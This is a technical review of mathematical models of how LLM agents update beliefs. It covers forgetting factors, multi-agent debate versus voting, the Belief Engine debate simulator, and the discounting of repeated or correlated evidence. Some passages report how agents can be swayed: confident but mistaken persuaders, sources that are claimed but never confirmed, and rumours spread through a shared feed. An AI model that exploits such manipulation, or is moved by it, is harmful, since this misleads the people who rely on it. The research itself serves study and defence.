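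The agent's belief is then the average of everything it has heard. If all the agents hear each other, they hear nearly the same comments and end up with nearly the same belief. Agents also converge in a connected network where each hears only a few others. The agent with the highest belief hears nobody higher, so its belief keeps falling until its neighbours are as high as it is. The same then applies to their neighbours, and so on through the network. The steps get smaller as the counts grow, but their sum has no finite limit, so beliefs don't stop moving before the gaps have closed. The argument assumes that comments convey beliefs accurately and that no agent is committed.

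With $\gamma$ below 1, the total count stops growing once it reaches $\kappa+w/(1-\gamma)$. The newest comment therefore always has some effect, and so does the starting belief. Setting $b'=b$ shows where the agent settles if the comments it hears average $\bar e$:

$$b^*=\lambda_0\,b_0+(1-\lambda_0)\,\bar e,\qquad \lambda_0=\frac{\kappa(1-\gamma)}{\kappa(1-\gamma)+w}$$

This is the resting point of Friedkin and Johnsen's model, with $\lambda_0$ as the permanent weight of the starting belief. At $\gamma$ = 0.7, that weight is 23 per cent for an agent with $\kappa$ = 1, 55 per cent for $\kappa$ = 4 and 83 per cent for $\kappa$ = 16. Agents with different starting beliefs can therefore disagree forever, but only because the starting counts are exempt from forgetting. If those counts also faded, the agents would follow whatever they had heard most recently, and their disagreement would not last.

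### Tests with 20 agents

Akbar and colleagues had 20 agents discuss whether the fictional town of Aldenvale should expand its railway or keep its roads. They invented the town so that the language models would have no strong prior on the question. Every agent spoke once per round for 20 rounds and heard all the others. The team ran each condition five times with each of four models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

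In one condition, agents at the two extremes had a prior strength of 16, and more pliable agents between them had a prior strength of 1. With $\gamma$ = 0.7, the agents at the extremes kept their positions and the others settled between them. The equations predicted the agents' final beliefs closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.93 to 0.99 depending on the model. (An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect fit, and a negative value means the predictions are worse than guessing the average for every agent.) Akbar and colleagues then repeated the test without forgetting on GPT-5.4 mini.

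| Result on GPT-5.4 mini | $\gamma$ = 0.7 | $\gamma$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of final beliefs | 0.053 | 0.0001 |
| Fit to the predicted final beliefs ($R^2$) | 0.97 | −1.1 |
| Relative error when estimating $\kappa$ from behaviour | 0.49 | 1.41 |

They chose 0.7 before these runs because it had produced lasting disagreement in simulations without a language model. It is not an estimate of how fast people or models forget, and it gives the agents a very short memory. Each agent receives 19 comments per round, and the latest ten make up 97 per cent of the evidence it retains.

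When every agent was pliable, with $\kappa$ = 0.1, all the groups reached near-consensus. The starting beliefs averaged 0.50, so the consensus should have been close to that. It was 0.50 with GPT-5.4 and 0.44 with GPT-5.4 mini, but 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. The errors came from translating beliefs into text and back. The two GPT models made moderate views sound more extreme on both sides, so their errors largely cancelled out. With Llama, every comment came across as more favourable to roads than the speaker's belief. Claude exaggerated only the pro-road side, so a belief of 0.35 reached listeners as 0.24. These small errors added up because the pliable agents' weak priors did little to correct them. Agents with strong priors stayed close to the predicted values on all four models.

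Akbar and colleagues also tried to infer $\kappa$ from how far each comment moved a listener. They tested seven prior strengths from 0.5 to 32 and solved the update equation for $\kappa$, using the speaker's true belief in place of the appraiser's reading. The seven estimates were in the right order for every model, though most were too low. They ranged from 2.5 to 3.8 for a true value of 4, and from 25 to 30 for a true value of 32. Since the software computes every update from $\kappa$, the test shows that short comments convey a stance fairly well. It doesn't show that a language model left to revise its own opinions has a stable stubbornness that a designer could set.

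The layer cannot produce a *tipping point*, a size of committed minority at which the majority suddenly changes sides. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the group is committed to a belief of 1, and that the other agents share a starting belief $b_0$ and a current belief *b*. The comments they hear then average $f+(1-f)b$. Substituting this for $\bar e$, with *w* = 1, gives their final belief:

$$b^*=\frac{\kappa(1-\gamma)\,b_0+f}{\kappa(1-\gamma)+f}$$

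For neutral agents with $\kappa$ = 4 and $\gamma$ = 0.7, a committed minority of 5 per cent raises the settled belief to 0.52, one of 20 per cent to 0.57, and one of 40 per cent to 0.63, with no jump at any size. The belief also varies smoothly with *f* before the agents settle, because each update is a weighted average and any finite chain of such updates is smooth in *f*. In the simulations, the majority's belief rose smoothly on all four models as the minority grew from 5 to 40 per cent. However, experiments with people and with groups of language models have found thresholds, so a layer meant to reproduce them needs an extra rule, such as ignoring a view until enough others hold it.

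Without forgetting, a committed minority of any size eventually persuades everyone else, because nothing anchors the others' beliefs, but this can take a very long time. With 5 per cent committed and $\kappa$ = 4, halving the majority's distance from the minority takes several million comments.

### What forgetting gains and loses

To see the trade-off, suppose an agent with $\kappa$ = 4 starts out neutral on compulsory voting. It hears 20 items that fully support the policy and then items that fully oppose it, each with a weight of 1.

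| | $\gamma$ = 1 | $\gamma$ = 0.9 | $\gamma$ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after 20 supporting items | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Belief after one contrary item | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Contrary items needed to reach neutral or below | 20 | 6 | 2 |

With perfect memory, the counts after 20 supporting items are 22 and 2, so it takes 20 contrary items to equalize them. At $\gamma$ = 0.7, the 20 supporting items count as only 3.3, and two contrary items are enough. Such fast forgetting is useful if the early items were one slogan repeated 20 times or if the facts have changed, but harmful if the early items were 20 sound studies and the two contrary items are a persuader's latest messages.

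Forgetting also limits how confident the agent can become. At $\gamma$ = 0.7, its confidence cannot exceed 0.73, even after a thousand sound studies, because the starting belief keeps a weight of 55 per cent.

Raising the prior strength $\kappa$ does not remove the problem. With $\kappa$ = 16 and $\gamma$ = 0.7, the agent reaches only 0.59 after the 20 supporting items, and two contrary items still bring it back to neutral. For an agent that starts neutral, the prior adds equally to both sides, so $\kappa$ changes how far the belief moves but not how many contrary items are needed to reverse it. Neither $\kappa$ nor $\gamma$ depends on whether an argument is new or repeated, so any novelty weighting would have to go into the weight *w*.

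### Forgetting measured in language models

Akbar and colleagues chose a forgetting factor for their agents, but Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, estimated one from the behaviour of language models. They gave each model a sequence of 100 observations and, at every step, read its probabilities for the next one. One task used rolls of a loaded die whose favoured face changed after roll 50. The other used numbers scattered around an average of 2, which switched to −2 after the 50th number.

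Zhang and colleagues compared these probabilities with those of a Bayesian calculation that raises its belief distribution to the power $\gamma$ before each new observation, choosing the $\gamma$ that gave the closest match over the whole sequence. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B. The best value was below 1 for all six models on both tasks, so every model gave less weight to older observations. The instruction-tuned versions discounted older observations more heavily, and each model family had a characteristic rate. The remaining mismatch between a model and its best-fitting calculation was typically less than 13 per cent of the total error.

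This is good evidence that the models' predictions leaned towards recent data, but not that the models forget when they shouldn't. Both sequences contained a sudden change, and forgetting helps after a change. Ten observations after the switch in the second task, a plain average of all the data would still be about 1.3, while an average with $\gamma$ = 0.9 would be about −0.6. A Bayesian who expected the world to change would also discount old data. The mechanism is unclear too. Zhang and colleagues report that Llama followed the calculation more closely when its attention to past observations was higher (a correlation of −0.85 between attention and mismatch). Yet they also list among their contributions that the quality of the inference is "decoupled" from the size of the attention scores.

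Unlike the belief layer, their rule fades the prior along with the evidence, so it produces no permanent pull towards the starting belief. Their results therefore support the forgetting in Akbar and colleagues' equations, but not the prior's exemption from it, which sustains disagreement. The tasks also involved no arguments, and a model may retain a striking objection much longer than the result of a die roll.

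Text evidence does seem to follow less regular rules. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o questions on science, trivia and school mathematics, together with passages of different kinds, and recorded each answer and the model's confidence in it. A correct supporting passage raised confidence throughout, as Bayes' theorem requires. The other passages had less orderly effects:

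- *False passages.* Kim and colleagues replaced every sentence with one that contradicted it. GPT-4o's stated confidence on the mathematics questions fell only from 0.92 to 0.88. GPT-3.5's *rose* from 0.74 to 0.93, while its accuracy fell from 8 to 2 per cent.
- *Mixed passages.* They kept the correct passage and added contradictions of half its sentences. Both models usually responded almost as if the contradictions were absent. On science questions, more contradictions made little difference as long as the correct sentences remained.
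- *Irrelevant passages.* A passage from another question in the same set should have changed nothing, but it lowered GPT-3.5's confidence on science questions from 0.85 to 0.71. Passages from an entirely different field distracted the models less.

The results for false passages are weaker evidence against Bayesian updating than they look. Kim and colleagues measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave, and that answer could change. If a false passage persuades a model of a new answer, Bayes' theorem would predict high confidence in that answer for a reader who trusts the passage. The results for mixed and irrelevant passages are harder to reconcile with Bayesian updating. In the pseudo-count model, every contrary sentence subtracts something, no matter how many correct sentences accompany it, and no choice of $\gamma$ would remove that effect. Both language models tested are also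 now old, and the study did not follow any belief over several turns.

### Does debate bring beliefs closer to the truth?

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that, under certain conditions, discussion does not make agents more accurate, even though they update on one another's answers. They studied *multi-agent debate*, in which several model instances answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. The group's final answer is usually the most common one in the last round.

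Their model extends the pseudo-counts from two sides to any number of possible answers, with no forgetting. An agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of its total count. It then adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave it, including itself. Let *S* be an agent's total count, *p* its belief in the correct answer, *m* the number of answers it reads, and $\bar p$ the average belief in the correct answer among the agents that gave them. The agent expects to read $m\bar p$ correct answers, so its expected belief after the round is

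$$\mathbb{E}[p']=\frac{S\,p+m\,\bar p}{S+m}$$

If $\bar p=p$, the right side equals *p*. A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value, and the theorem states that an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale whenever $\bar p=p$. This symmetry condition holds throughout a debate among copies of one model that start with the same counts and read all the answers, because their counts stay identical. It generally fails for an agent that differs from its neighbours. For example, if an agent at 0.3 is surrounded by agents at 0.7, its belief in the correct answer is expected to rise and theirs to fall.

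Suppose five copies of a model each start with a count of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each has a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly. If three answer correctly, every agent's counts become 6 and 4, and its belief in the correct answer stays at 60 per cent. If all five do, that belief rises to 80 per cent, and if only one does, it falls to 40. The average over all possible outcomes is exactly 60 per cent. Debate makes the agents more alike and more committed to whichever answer happened to be popular early on, but it doesn't improve their average accuracy.

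Voting improves accuracy because independent errors partly cancel. If these five agents vote immediately, the majority is correct 68 per cent of the time. If they debate for one round first, this drops to 67 per cent because their errors are no longer independent. Voting helps only if the correct answer is the most likely one to begin with. If each agent were right 40 per cent of the time, the majority would be right only 32 per cent of the time.

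Choi and colleagues compared the two procedures in groups of five agents on seven tests, including tests of arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. The table shows average accuracy when every agent reads all the answers.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

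The averages hide large differences between tests. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 99 per cent by voting, but 76 per cent after two rounds of debate and 67 per cent after three, compared with 81 per cent for a single agent. A martingale with more correlated errors can hardly explain a drop that large, so debate was probably harmful there rather than neutral. Over the other six tests, Qwen's averages were almost equal, at 73.2 per cent for voting and 73.4 for debate. Llama did better by voting even without arithmetic. Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) places their work among several increasingly sceptical audits of debate, one of which found that majority pressure suppressed independent correction in logic puzzles.

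They also tried making some answers persist. When the software froze every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, accuracy on the logic test after five rounds rose from 50 to 68 per cent. This is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the correct answers. In two practical versions, agents either kept any answer that matched the previous majority or switched to the majority's answer with a probability of 30 per cent. These rules raised Qwen's average after five rounds from about 71 per cent to 75 and 76 per cent, still slightly below a plain vote. Persistence helps when correct answers persist more than wrong ones, and the majority is only a rough guide to which answers are correct.

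### Replies to the martingale theorem

Several groups accept the theorem and look for ways to break its symmetry. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has each agent state its confidence from 0 to 10 and gives confident answers more weight in the counts. It proves that the expected belief in the correct answer then rises, provided that confident answers are more often correct. Suppose an agent with counts of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for the wrong one reads one answer from a peer who is right 60 per cent of the time. If a correct answer adds 1 and a wrong one adds 0.5, the agent's expected belief in the correct answer rises from 60 to 61.8 per cent. If the weights are swapped, it falls. A confident but mistaken persuader therefore lowers belief in the correct answer more under this rule than under simple counting.

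Language models often overstate their confidence, so Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to report it accurately and to use other agents' reports. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions not used in training, a plain vote scored 33.5 per cent with Qwen and 29.0 with Llama, while the trained debaters scored 35.0 and 35.2. The team also started some debates from a deliberately varied set of answers, chosen from ten attempts. In these debates, models trained for confidence scored 36.1 and 35.2 per cent, and models trained only to pick the best answer scored 35.3 and 35.0. The confidence signal therefore added less than one percentage point on this test.

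Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, point out that real agents do more than count answers. They also read the reasoning and form their own judgement of it, which the paper calls *private critique*. Liu and colleagues add this judgement to the counts as extra evidence with a fixed total. If it favours the correct answer by more than the agent's current belief does, the agent's expected belief goes up by

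$$\frac{\delta}{S+C}$$

where $\delta$ is the extra weight that the critique puts on the correct answer, *S* is the agent's existing total count, and *C* is everything that the round adds to it. Consider again an agent with counts of 3 and 2 that reads five answers. A critique worth one count, 90 per cent of it on the correct answer, gives $\delta$ = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The expected belief rises by 0.3/11, or 2.7 percentage points. The same advantage in the next round adds only 0.3/17, or 1.8 points, because the total has grown. These diminishing returns come from the assumption of perfect memory. With a forgetting factor below 1, the total would level off, and later critiques would keep their force.

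To train this skill, Liu and colleagues had a model attempt a mathematics problem several times. They then showed it two of its attempts, one with its most common answer and one with its second most common, and rewarded it for reaching the correct answer. Before this training, a vote among five copies of Qwen3 8B scored an average of 54.2 per cent on four mathematics tests, and one round of debate lowered the score to 53.6. After training, debate raised the score from 56.7 to 61.6. The starting score in each case came from a vote among the same agents, so better individual solving does not explain all of the improvement. Smaller models gained less, and debate still made Qwen3 4B slightly worse on one of the four tests. All the tests were in mathematics, where training can reward correct answers automatically, so it is unclear whether critique of this kind would help on a question such as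 compulsory voting.

In a rival theorem, Hu and colleagues (2025) model each answer as evidence about a hidden concept, such as the right way to understand the problem. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) restates the result. Each agent multiplies the likelihoods of all the answers it reads, as in the log-odds formula, so one highly informative answer can outweigh several weak ones. The theorem assumes that answers are independent given the concept, and that at least one initial answer fits the true concept better than any other concept. Under these and further technical conditions, debate beats a majority vote on the initial answers.

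For example, suppose four agents give a wrong answer with little justification, and each such answer is half as likely under the true concept as under the false one. A fifth agent gives a proof that is 100 times as likely under the true concept. Starting from even odds, the combined odds are 100/16, or about 6 to 1 in favour of the truth. In Choi and colleagues' model, the same group adds four counts to the wrong answer and one to the correct answer. The two theorems reach different conclusions about debate because Choi and colleagues assume that agents only count answers, while the other theorem assumes that agents weigh their content.

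Hu and colleagues' model assumes that agents' answers are independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so multiplication counts a shared error several times. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses a similar model to explain why repeated or mutually consistent answers quickly dominate a debate, and why correlated answers can entrench a misconception. Part of Hu and colleagues' theorem poses little challenge to the martingale result. It establishes that agents do better in the next round if the pool contains a strongly correct answer than if it does not. This is equally true when agents only count answers, since each extra correct answer raises every agent's belief in the correct answer. The two results do conflict over whether debate beats voting.

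Yoa and colleagues reconcile the theorems by treating them as describing different situations, and propose using debate only where it is likely to help. In their system, a lead agent answers alone and consults others, one at a time, only if the probabilities of the words in its answer suggest that it is unsure. They prove that this makes the system more accurate than the lead agent alone if the agents it consults are correct often enough and correct answers persuade it. They also assume that when none of those agents is correct, consulting them does no harm on average. Their proof does not cover an unsure agent that faces a persistent, mistaken persuader.

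## Simulated debates with a record of each argument

The belief layer that Akbar and colleagues built gives a repeated objection as much weight as a new one. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate simulator that records every argument an agent encounters but excludes near-copies when computing the agent's stance.

### From a message to a reply

For each new message, the engine goes through five steps:

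1. *Extract arguments.* A language model splits the message into separate claims and marks each one as for or against the proposition. Anecdotes, worries and rhetorical questions count as claims if they could persuade someone.
2. *Judge evidence.* Each claim gets a strength between 0 and 1, either from the language model or from a small classifier trained on people's ratings of arguments. The software also checks whether the claim nearly duplicates an earlier one on the same side.
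3. *Update memory.* The software stores the claim with its side, its strength and its origin (a starting argument, the agent itself or the opponent). It marks each record as active or archived.
4. *Update the belief.* The software adds up the active records in log odds and converts the total into a stance between −1 and 1. Archived records stay readable but have no effect.
5. *Compose a reply.* A language model receives an instruction for one of ten levels of stance, the recent dialogue, and a few of the strongest active arguments. Each side gets places in proportion to its number of active records. With five arguments for compulsory voting, one against and room for five, the model sees four for and one against.

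The update in step 4 is

$$L=\sum_{i\ \text{active}}p_i\,\ln(1+s_i\,g_i),\qquad S=\frac{2}{1+e^{-L}}-1$$

Here *L* is the log odds and *S* is the stance. For argument *i*, $p_i$ is +1 if it supports the proposition and −1 if it opposes it, and $s_i$ is its strength. The factor $g_i$ scales how much the argument counts. It equals *a*, the *prior anchoring*, for starting arguments and *u*, the *evidence uptake*, for all later ones, including the agent's own. The stance is twice the probability minus 1, so a stance of 0.60 means a probability of 80 per cent.

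Suppose an agent starts with five arguments for compulsory voting, each of strength 0.8, and *a* = 0.4. Each multiplies the odds by 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.32, so together they give odds of about 4 to 1. With *u* = 0.4, an objection of strength 0.8 divides the odds by 1.32.

| What the agent has heard | Odds in favour | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| Five starting arguments | 4.01 | 0.60 |
| One objection as well | 3.04 | 0.50 |
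| The same objection five times, counted once | 3.04 | 0.50 |
| The same objection five times, counted every time | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Five different objections | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The engine has no forgetting factor, so an argument from the first round counts as much as one from the last. When *u* is 1 or below, a single argument can at most double or halve the odds. At *u* = 0.4, the voting agent would need five objections of perfect strength to turn against the proposition, even if one of them were conclusive.

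Raising the anchoring parameter *a* from 0.4 to 0.8 moves the agent's starting stance from 0.60 to 0.84, but each objection still subtracts the same amount from the log odds. The agent is harder to win over because it starts further away, which is slightly different from what the name "anchoring" suggests. In Akbar and colleagues' layer, by contrast, a higher prior strength makes an agent move less from the same starting point.

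Errors in the records carry over into the calculation. Yang and colleagues tested the first two steps on 100 arguments that people had already labelled and rated. The extractor found at least one claim in 97 of them, and the strongest claim was on the correct side in 94 of those. However, it split 20 single arguments into several claims, which can make one argument count more than once. Strengths assigned by the language model barely correlated with people's ratings (*r* = 0.09). The classifier's scores correlated much better (*r* = 0.72), although its training data came from the same collection of arguments. The classifier reads only the extracted claim, so it can give the same score to a bare assertion and a well-documented version of it.

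### Changing uptake and anchoring

Yang and colleagues ran 15-round debates in which an agent that favoured compulsory voting faced a scripted opponent. They varied uptake (*u*) with anchoring (*a*) fixed at 0.7, then varied anchoring with uptake fixed at 0.4, running five debates at each setting. When GPT-4o mini wrote the agent's replies, the agent's final stance fell from 0.81 at the lowest uptake to −0.49 at the highest, and rose from −0.37 at the lowest anchoring to 0.80 at the highest. Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B showed the same pattern.

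The formula alone reproduces most of these results. In the uptake runs, eight starting arguments produced a stance of 0.93, which implies an average strength of about 0.73 if all eight were supportive. The last column of the table assumes that the opposing arguments outnumbered the agent's new supporting arguments by eight, and that all of these arguments had that strength.

| Setting (GPT-4o mini) | Starting stance from the formula | Observed final stance | Final stance from the formula |
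|---|---|---|---|
| *u* = 0.2, *a* = 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| *u* = 1.0, *a* = 0.7 | 0.93 | −0.49 | −0.49 |
| *u* = 0.4, *a* = 0.2 | 0.49 | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| *u* = 0.4, *a* = 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The sweeps therefore confirm that the controls work as designed, which is useful for a simulator but unsurprising. They also show that the choice of language model still affects the result. At the highest uptake, Qwen finished at −0.96 and Gemma at −0.99, which would require surpluses of about 13 and 16 opposing arguments, respectively. The opponent followed the same procedure each time, so the difference probably comes from the agents' own replies, which are also recorded.

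Counting an agent's own arguments as evidence is questionable, because an agent learns nothing by restating what it already believes. The formula nevertheless gives a newly worded claim from the agent the same factor *u* as a claim from its opponent. The engine partly corrects for this by applying a stricter duplicate check to the agent's own claims.

In a second set of debates, two agents started at 0.75 and −0.75. Open-minded agents had *u* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.2, and stubborn ones had *u* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.8. Each pairing debated each of ten topics three times. The initial gap of 1.5 shrank by an average of 1.08 between two open-minded agents and 0.33 between two stubborn ones. Two open-minded agents closed almost the whole gap on austerity (1.44) but only about a third of it on homeopathy (0.52).

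### Recognising a repeated argument

To find duplicates, the engine turns each claim into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures the cosine similarity between the new claim's embedding and that of each active claim on the same side. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If the highest similarity is below a threshold, the new claim counts in full. Otherwise, only the stronger of the new claim and its closest match stays active, or the older one if they are equally strong.

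This is a form of novelty weighting in which a claim counts either fully or not at all. Repeating an objection word for word doesn't help the opponent, but improving the wording helps a little, because the stronger version replaces the weaker one. In the voting example, rewording an objection to raise its strength from 0.8 to the maximum of 1 lowers the stance only from 0.50 to 0.48.

The result depends heavily on the similarity threshold. Yang and colleagues used 0.80 for the sweeps and 0.60 for the debates between two agents, with 0.50 and 0.45 for an agent's own claims. At 0.80, an opponent who rewords an objection so that it scores 0.79 receives full credit for it again, and five such rewordings would bring the voting agent to 0.00. A lower threshold catches more paraphrases but may also discard new arguments. For example, "enforcement is expensive" and "fines fall hardest on the poor"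 both concern penalties, but one could be true and the other false.

A threshold can also make the agent's stance depend on the order of arguments. Suppose a third objection, "fines are costly to enforce and unfair to the poor", resembles both of these, which do not resemble each other, and all three are equally strong. If the combined objection arrives last, the engine archives it and counts the other two, giving a stance of 0.39. If it arrives first, the engine archives the other two and counts only the combined one, giving 0.50.

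A graded rule would avoid the sudden jump at the threshold. It would multiply each argument's contribution by a novelty weight $n_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$L=\sum_i p_i\,n_i\,\ln(1+s_i\,g_i)$$

If the first hearing of an objection has a weight of 1 and each of four repeats has a weight of 0.25, the voting agent ends at 0.39. An agent that misjudges a paraphrase then makes a small error instead of a large one. The disadvantage is that repetition still has some effect, so an opponent who repeats the objection enough times can still win unless the weights shrink with each repeat.

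Five non-exhaustive searches of recent preprints found no agent system that changes a belief by an amount that depends on how novel an argument is. The closest systems use novelty to manage memory. *SAGE* (2026) gives each candidate memory a graded score that accounts for how many similar memories surround it, then uses the score to decide how to handle that memory. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) uses novelty as one of five factors in deciding what to store, though content type mattered most in its tests. Both systems affect which arguments an agent can later retrieve, but neither specifies how much an argument should change a belief.

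### The same point from independent sources

A repeated claim is still new evidence if it comes from an independent source, so an engine that archives the claim loses information, even if its paraphrase detector is perfect.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no method that uses only the reports can always distinguish copying from independent agreement. The paper also tests a duplicate-removal step on reports written by a language model, varying their similarity and true origins separately. Changing the similarity altered the estimated number of distinct groups by 1.43 (95 per cent interval 1.36 to 1.49), while a fourfold change in the number of true origins altered it by only 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.12). The step therefore detected similar text but almost no shared evidence.

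Where the origin is known, a graded discount has a firmer basis. Bara describes a rule, proposed by Wu in 2026, under which each of *m* reports from one origin counts

$$\frac{1}{1+\rho(m-1)}$$

times as much as an independent report. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the reports' errors. Bara shows that the rule is exact for numerical estimates whose errors are normally distributed, equally large and equally correlated. Applying it to arguments is only an approximation, but it gives a sense of how much the origin could matter to the voting agent after five objections of strength 0.8.

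| Correlation $\rho$ | Equivalent number of independent objections | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Repetition also has a limit under this rule. However many reports share an origin, they never count for more than $1/\rho$ independent ones.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measured the loss from counting each source only once. Language models were given a yes-or-no question and six reports, three from each of two sources, with each report correct 65 per cent of the time. The prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another, so the correct probability was known exactly. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth 3 independent reports if their errors were unrelated, 1.70 and 1.27 at two intermediate levels of dependence, and 1 if they were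 copies.

When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed an instruction to count each source once in all 744 cases, and their average squared error rose by 0.044. Answers that had been almost exactly right were now typically off by about 21 percentage points. The instruction also raised Claude Haiku 5.5's error by 0.030 when the errors were unrelated, but lowered it by the same amount when the reports were copies. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of the 744 cases, yet its error fell by 0.014 (95 per cent interval 0.006 to 0.022). An instruction that protects one agent from repetition can therefore make another ignore evidence, depending on how well each was already weighing the reports.

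Yang and colleagues record whether a claim came from the opponent, but not where the opponent got it. Asking the opponent would be unreliable. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to evidence even when nothing confirms the claim, so anyone who controls the text can give evidence extra weight by claiming a source for it. A system that gives credit for independent origins would have to record those origins outside the messages.

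### Withdrawing an argument

The engine recomputes the stance from its active records, so a researcher can undo an argument's effect by marking it inactive. If one objection lowers the voting agent's stance from 0.60 to 0.50, marking that objection inactive returns the stance to exactly 0.60. If the agent stored only its current stance, the researcher could not undo the objection without knowing how much it had moved the stance.

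An earlier version of the engine added each argument's contribution to the stance as it arrived, and kept that contribution even after archiving the record. Suppose an opponent makes the same objection five times, with strengths of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The engine recognises each new version as a duplicate and archives the weaker one. If it recomputes the stance, only the last version counts and the agent ends at 0.49. In the earlier version, all five contributions remain and the agent ends at 0.08, although its memory lists a single active objection. If the opponent had opened with the strongest version, the agent would have ended at 0.49 under either method, because the engine would not have accepted the weaker ones.

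Yang and colleagues ran their sweeps with this earlier method. Both methods use the same contributions, so the general effects of *u* and *a* do not depend on the choice of method, but the exact final stances may depend on it. A reader explaining one of those stances from the active records alone could get the wrong answer.

Recomputing removes only the records that someone has withdrawn. Suppose three objections to compulsory voting rest on one turnout study that turns out to be wrong. The engine stores the objections as separate claims with no link to the study, so someone must find and withdraw each one. Rebutting an objection does not automatically withdraw it either. The engine records the rebuttal as a supporting argument, and the objection keeps its full weight.

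*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) suggests that systems should record which pieces of evidence support each conclusion and which connections an agent added itself, so that if a premise fails, the other conclusions that depend on it are easy to find. In the paper's experiments, agents that read the same feed accepted a rumour more than half the time under majority voting. They still did when a judge who could see the original material reviewed the case, so keeping the evidence available was not enough to correct the conclusion.

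### Comparison with agents that update themselves

An alternative to the engine is to ask a language model to revise its own stance after each message. Yang and colleagues compared the two methods in debates on five topics, including compulsory voting, between agents with starting stances of 0.75 and −0.75. One group of self-updating agents saw their previous stance and the dialogue, and another also received stored arguments. Each debate had 15 rounds, and each setup was run three times per topic. The table shows the final gap between the two agents' stances, averaged over the five topics.

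| Setup | Final gap |
|---|---|
| Belief Engine, GPT-4o mini | 0.30 |
| Belief Engine, GPT-5.4 mini | 0.33 |
| Belief Engine, Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.31 |
| Belief Engine, Gemma 4 E4B | 0.37 |
| Self-updating, GPT-5.4 mini | 0.75 |
| Self-updating with stored arguments, GPT-5.4 mini | 0.76 |

The engine's agents converged more on average, but the comparison is flawed because the two groups were measured differently. The engine's figures are its internal stances, while a separate language model judged the self-updating agents from their text. When Yang and colleagues checked the judge against the engine's own stances, its scores correlated closely with them (*r* = 0.97) but slightly understated extreme views. Understating extreme views would make the self-updating agents look closer together, so it probably does not explain their wider gap. When the judge scored every setup on one topic, subsidies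 for journalism, most of the engine's agents again ended closer together.

A smaller gap between agents' final positions is not necessarily a better result. On compulsory voting, the engine's GPT-5.4 mini agent that began in favour ended more opposed than its opponent, at −0.37 on average against −0.08. This is odd, because both agents heard the same debate. The stricter duplicate check on an agent's own claims may have contributed, since it leaves the other side's claims with more influence. Results also varied by topic. On whether social media does more harm than good, the self-updating agents without stored arguments finished 0.31 apart, and the engine's Gemma agents finished 0.89 apart.

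Yang and colleagues later compared the engine with prompted self-updating in 150 debates, using the same judge for both. The engine's agents began these debates from a fixed stance, which only later arguments changed. The starting arguments could still appear in replies, but *a* had no effect on the numbers, so the comparison tests how the engine handles new arguments, not anchoring. An earlier version of *Belief Engine* reported that the engine's stances followed smoother and more reproducible paths than those of self-updating agents. One would expect such paths from a fixed formula with small steps, whether or not the steps are the right size.

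A further study of 500 debates examined the engine's components, again with *a* having no numerical effect. It was inconclusive about whether removing repeated claims changes how much agents disagree at the end. The formula does not clearly predict the effect either, because ignoring an opponent's repeated claims keeps an agent closer to its original side, while ignoring its own makes it less entrenched. When both agents repeat themselves, these effects oppose each other. Even a precise estimate of zero effect would not show whether removing repeated claims improved the agents' beliefs, because agents can disagree by the same amount whether their reasons are good or bad.

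### What an imposed rule can show

Yang and colleagues chose the formula, so their debates are not evidence that language models update in log odds or resist repetition. Their repeated-claim test, for instance, checks how the engine's filter handles a claim it has already counted. A model without the engine might respond to repetition quite differently. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) gives some reason to expect a difference. It found that models, unlike people, favour topical similarity over novelty when judging whether an argument would change someone's mind.

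A researcher cannot infer the settings from the final stance either. With *a* and *u* both at 0.4, the voting agent starts at 0.60 and reaches 0.00 after five different objections of strength 0.8. With both at 0.8, it starts at 0.84 and also reaches 0.00. Yang and colleagues found many such pairs when they replayed human discussions through the formula. To tell the settings apart, a researcher needs the stance after each argument, and preferably debates that stop at different points.

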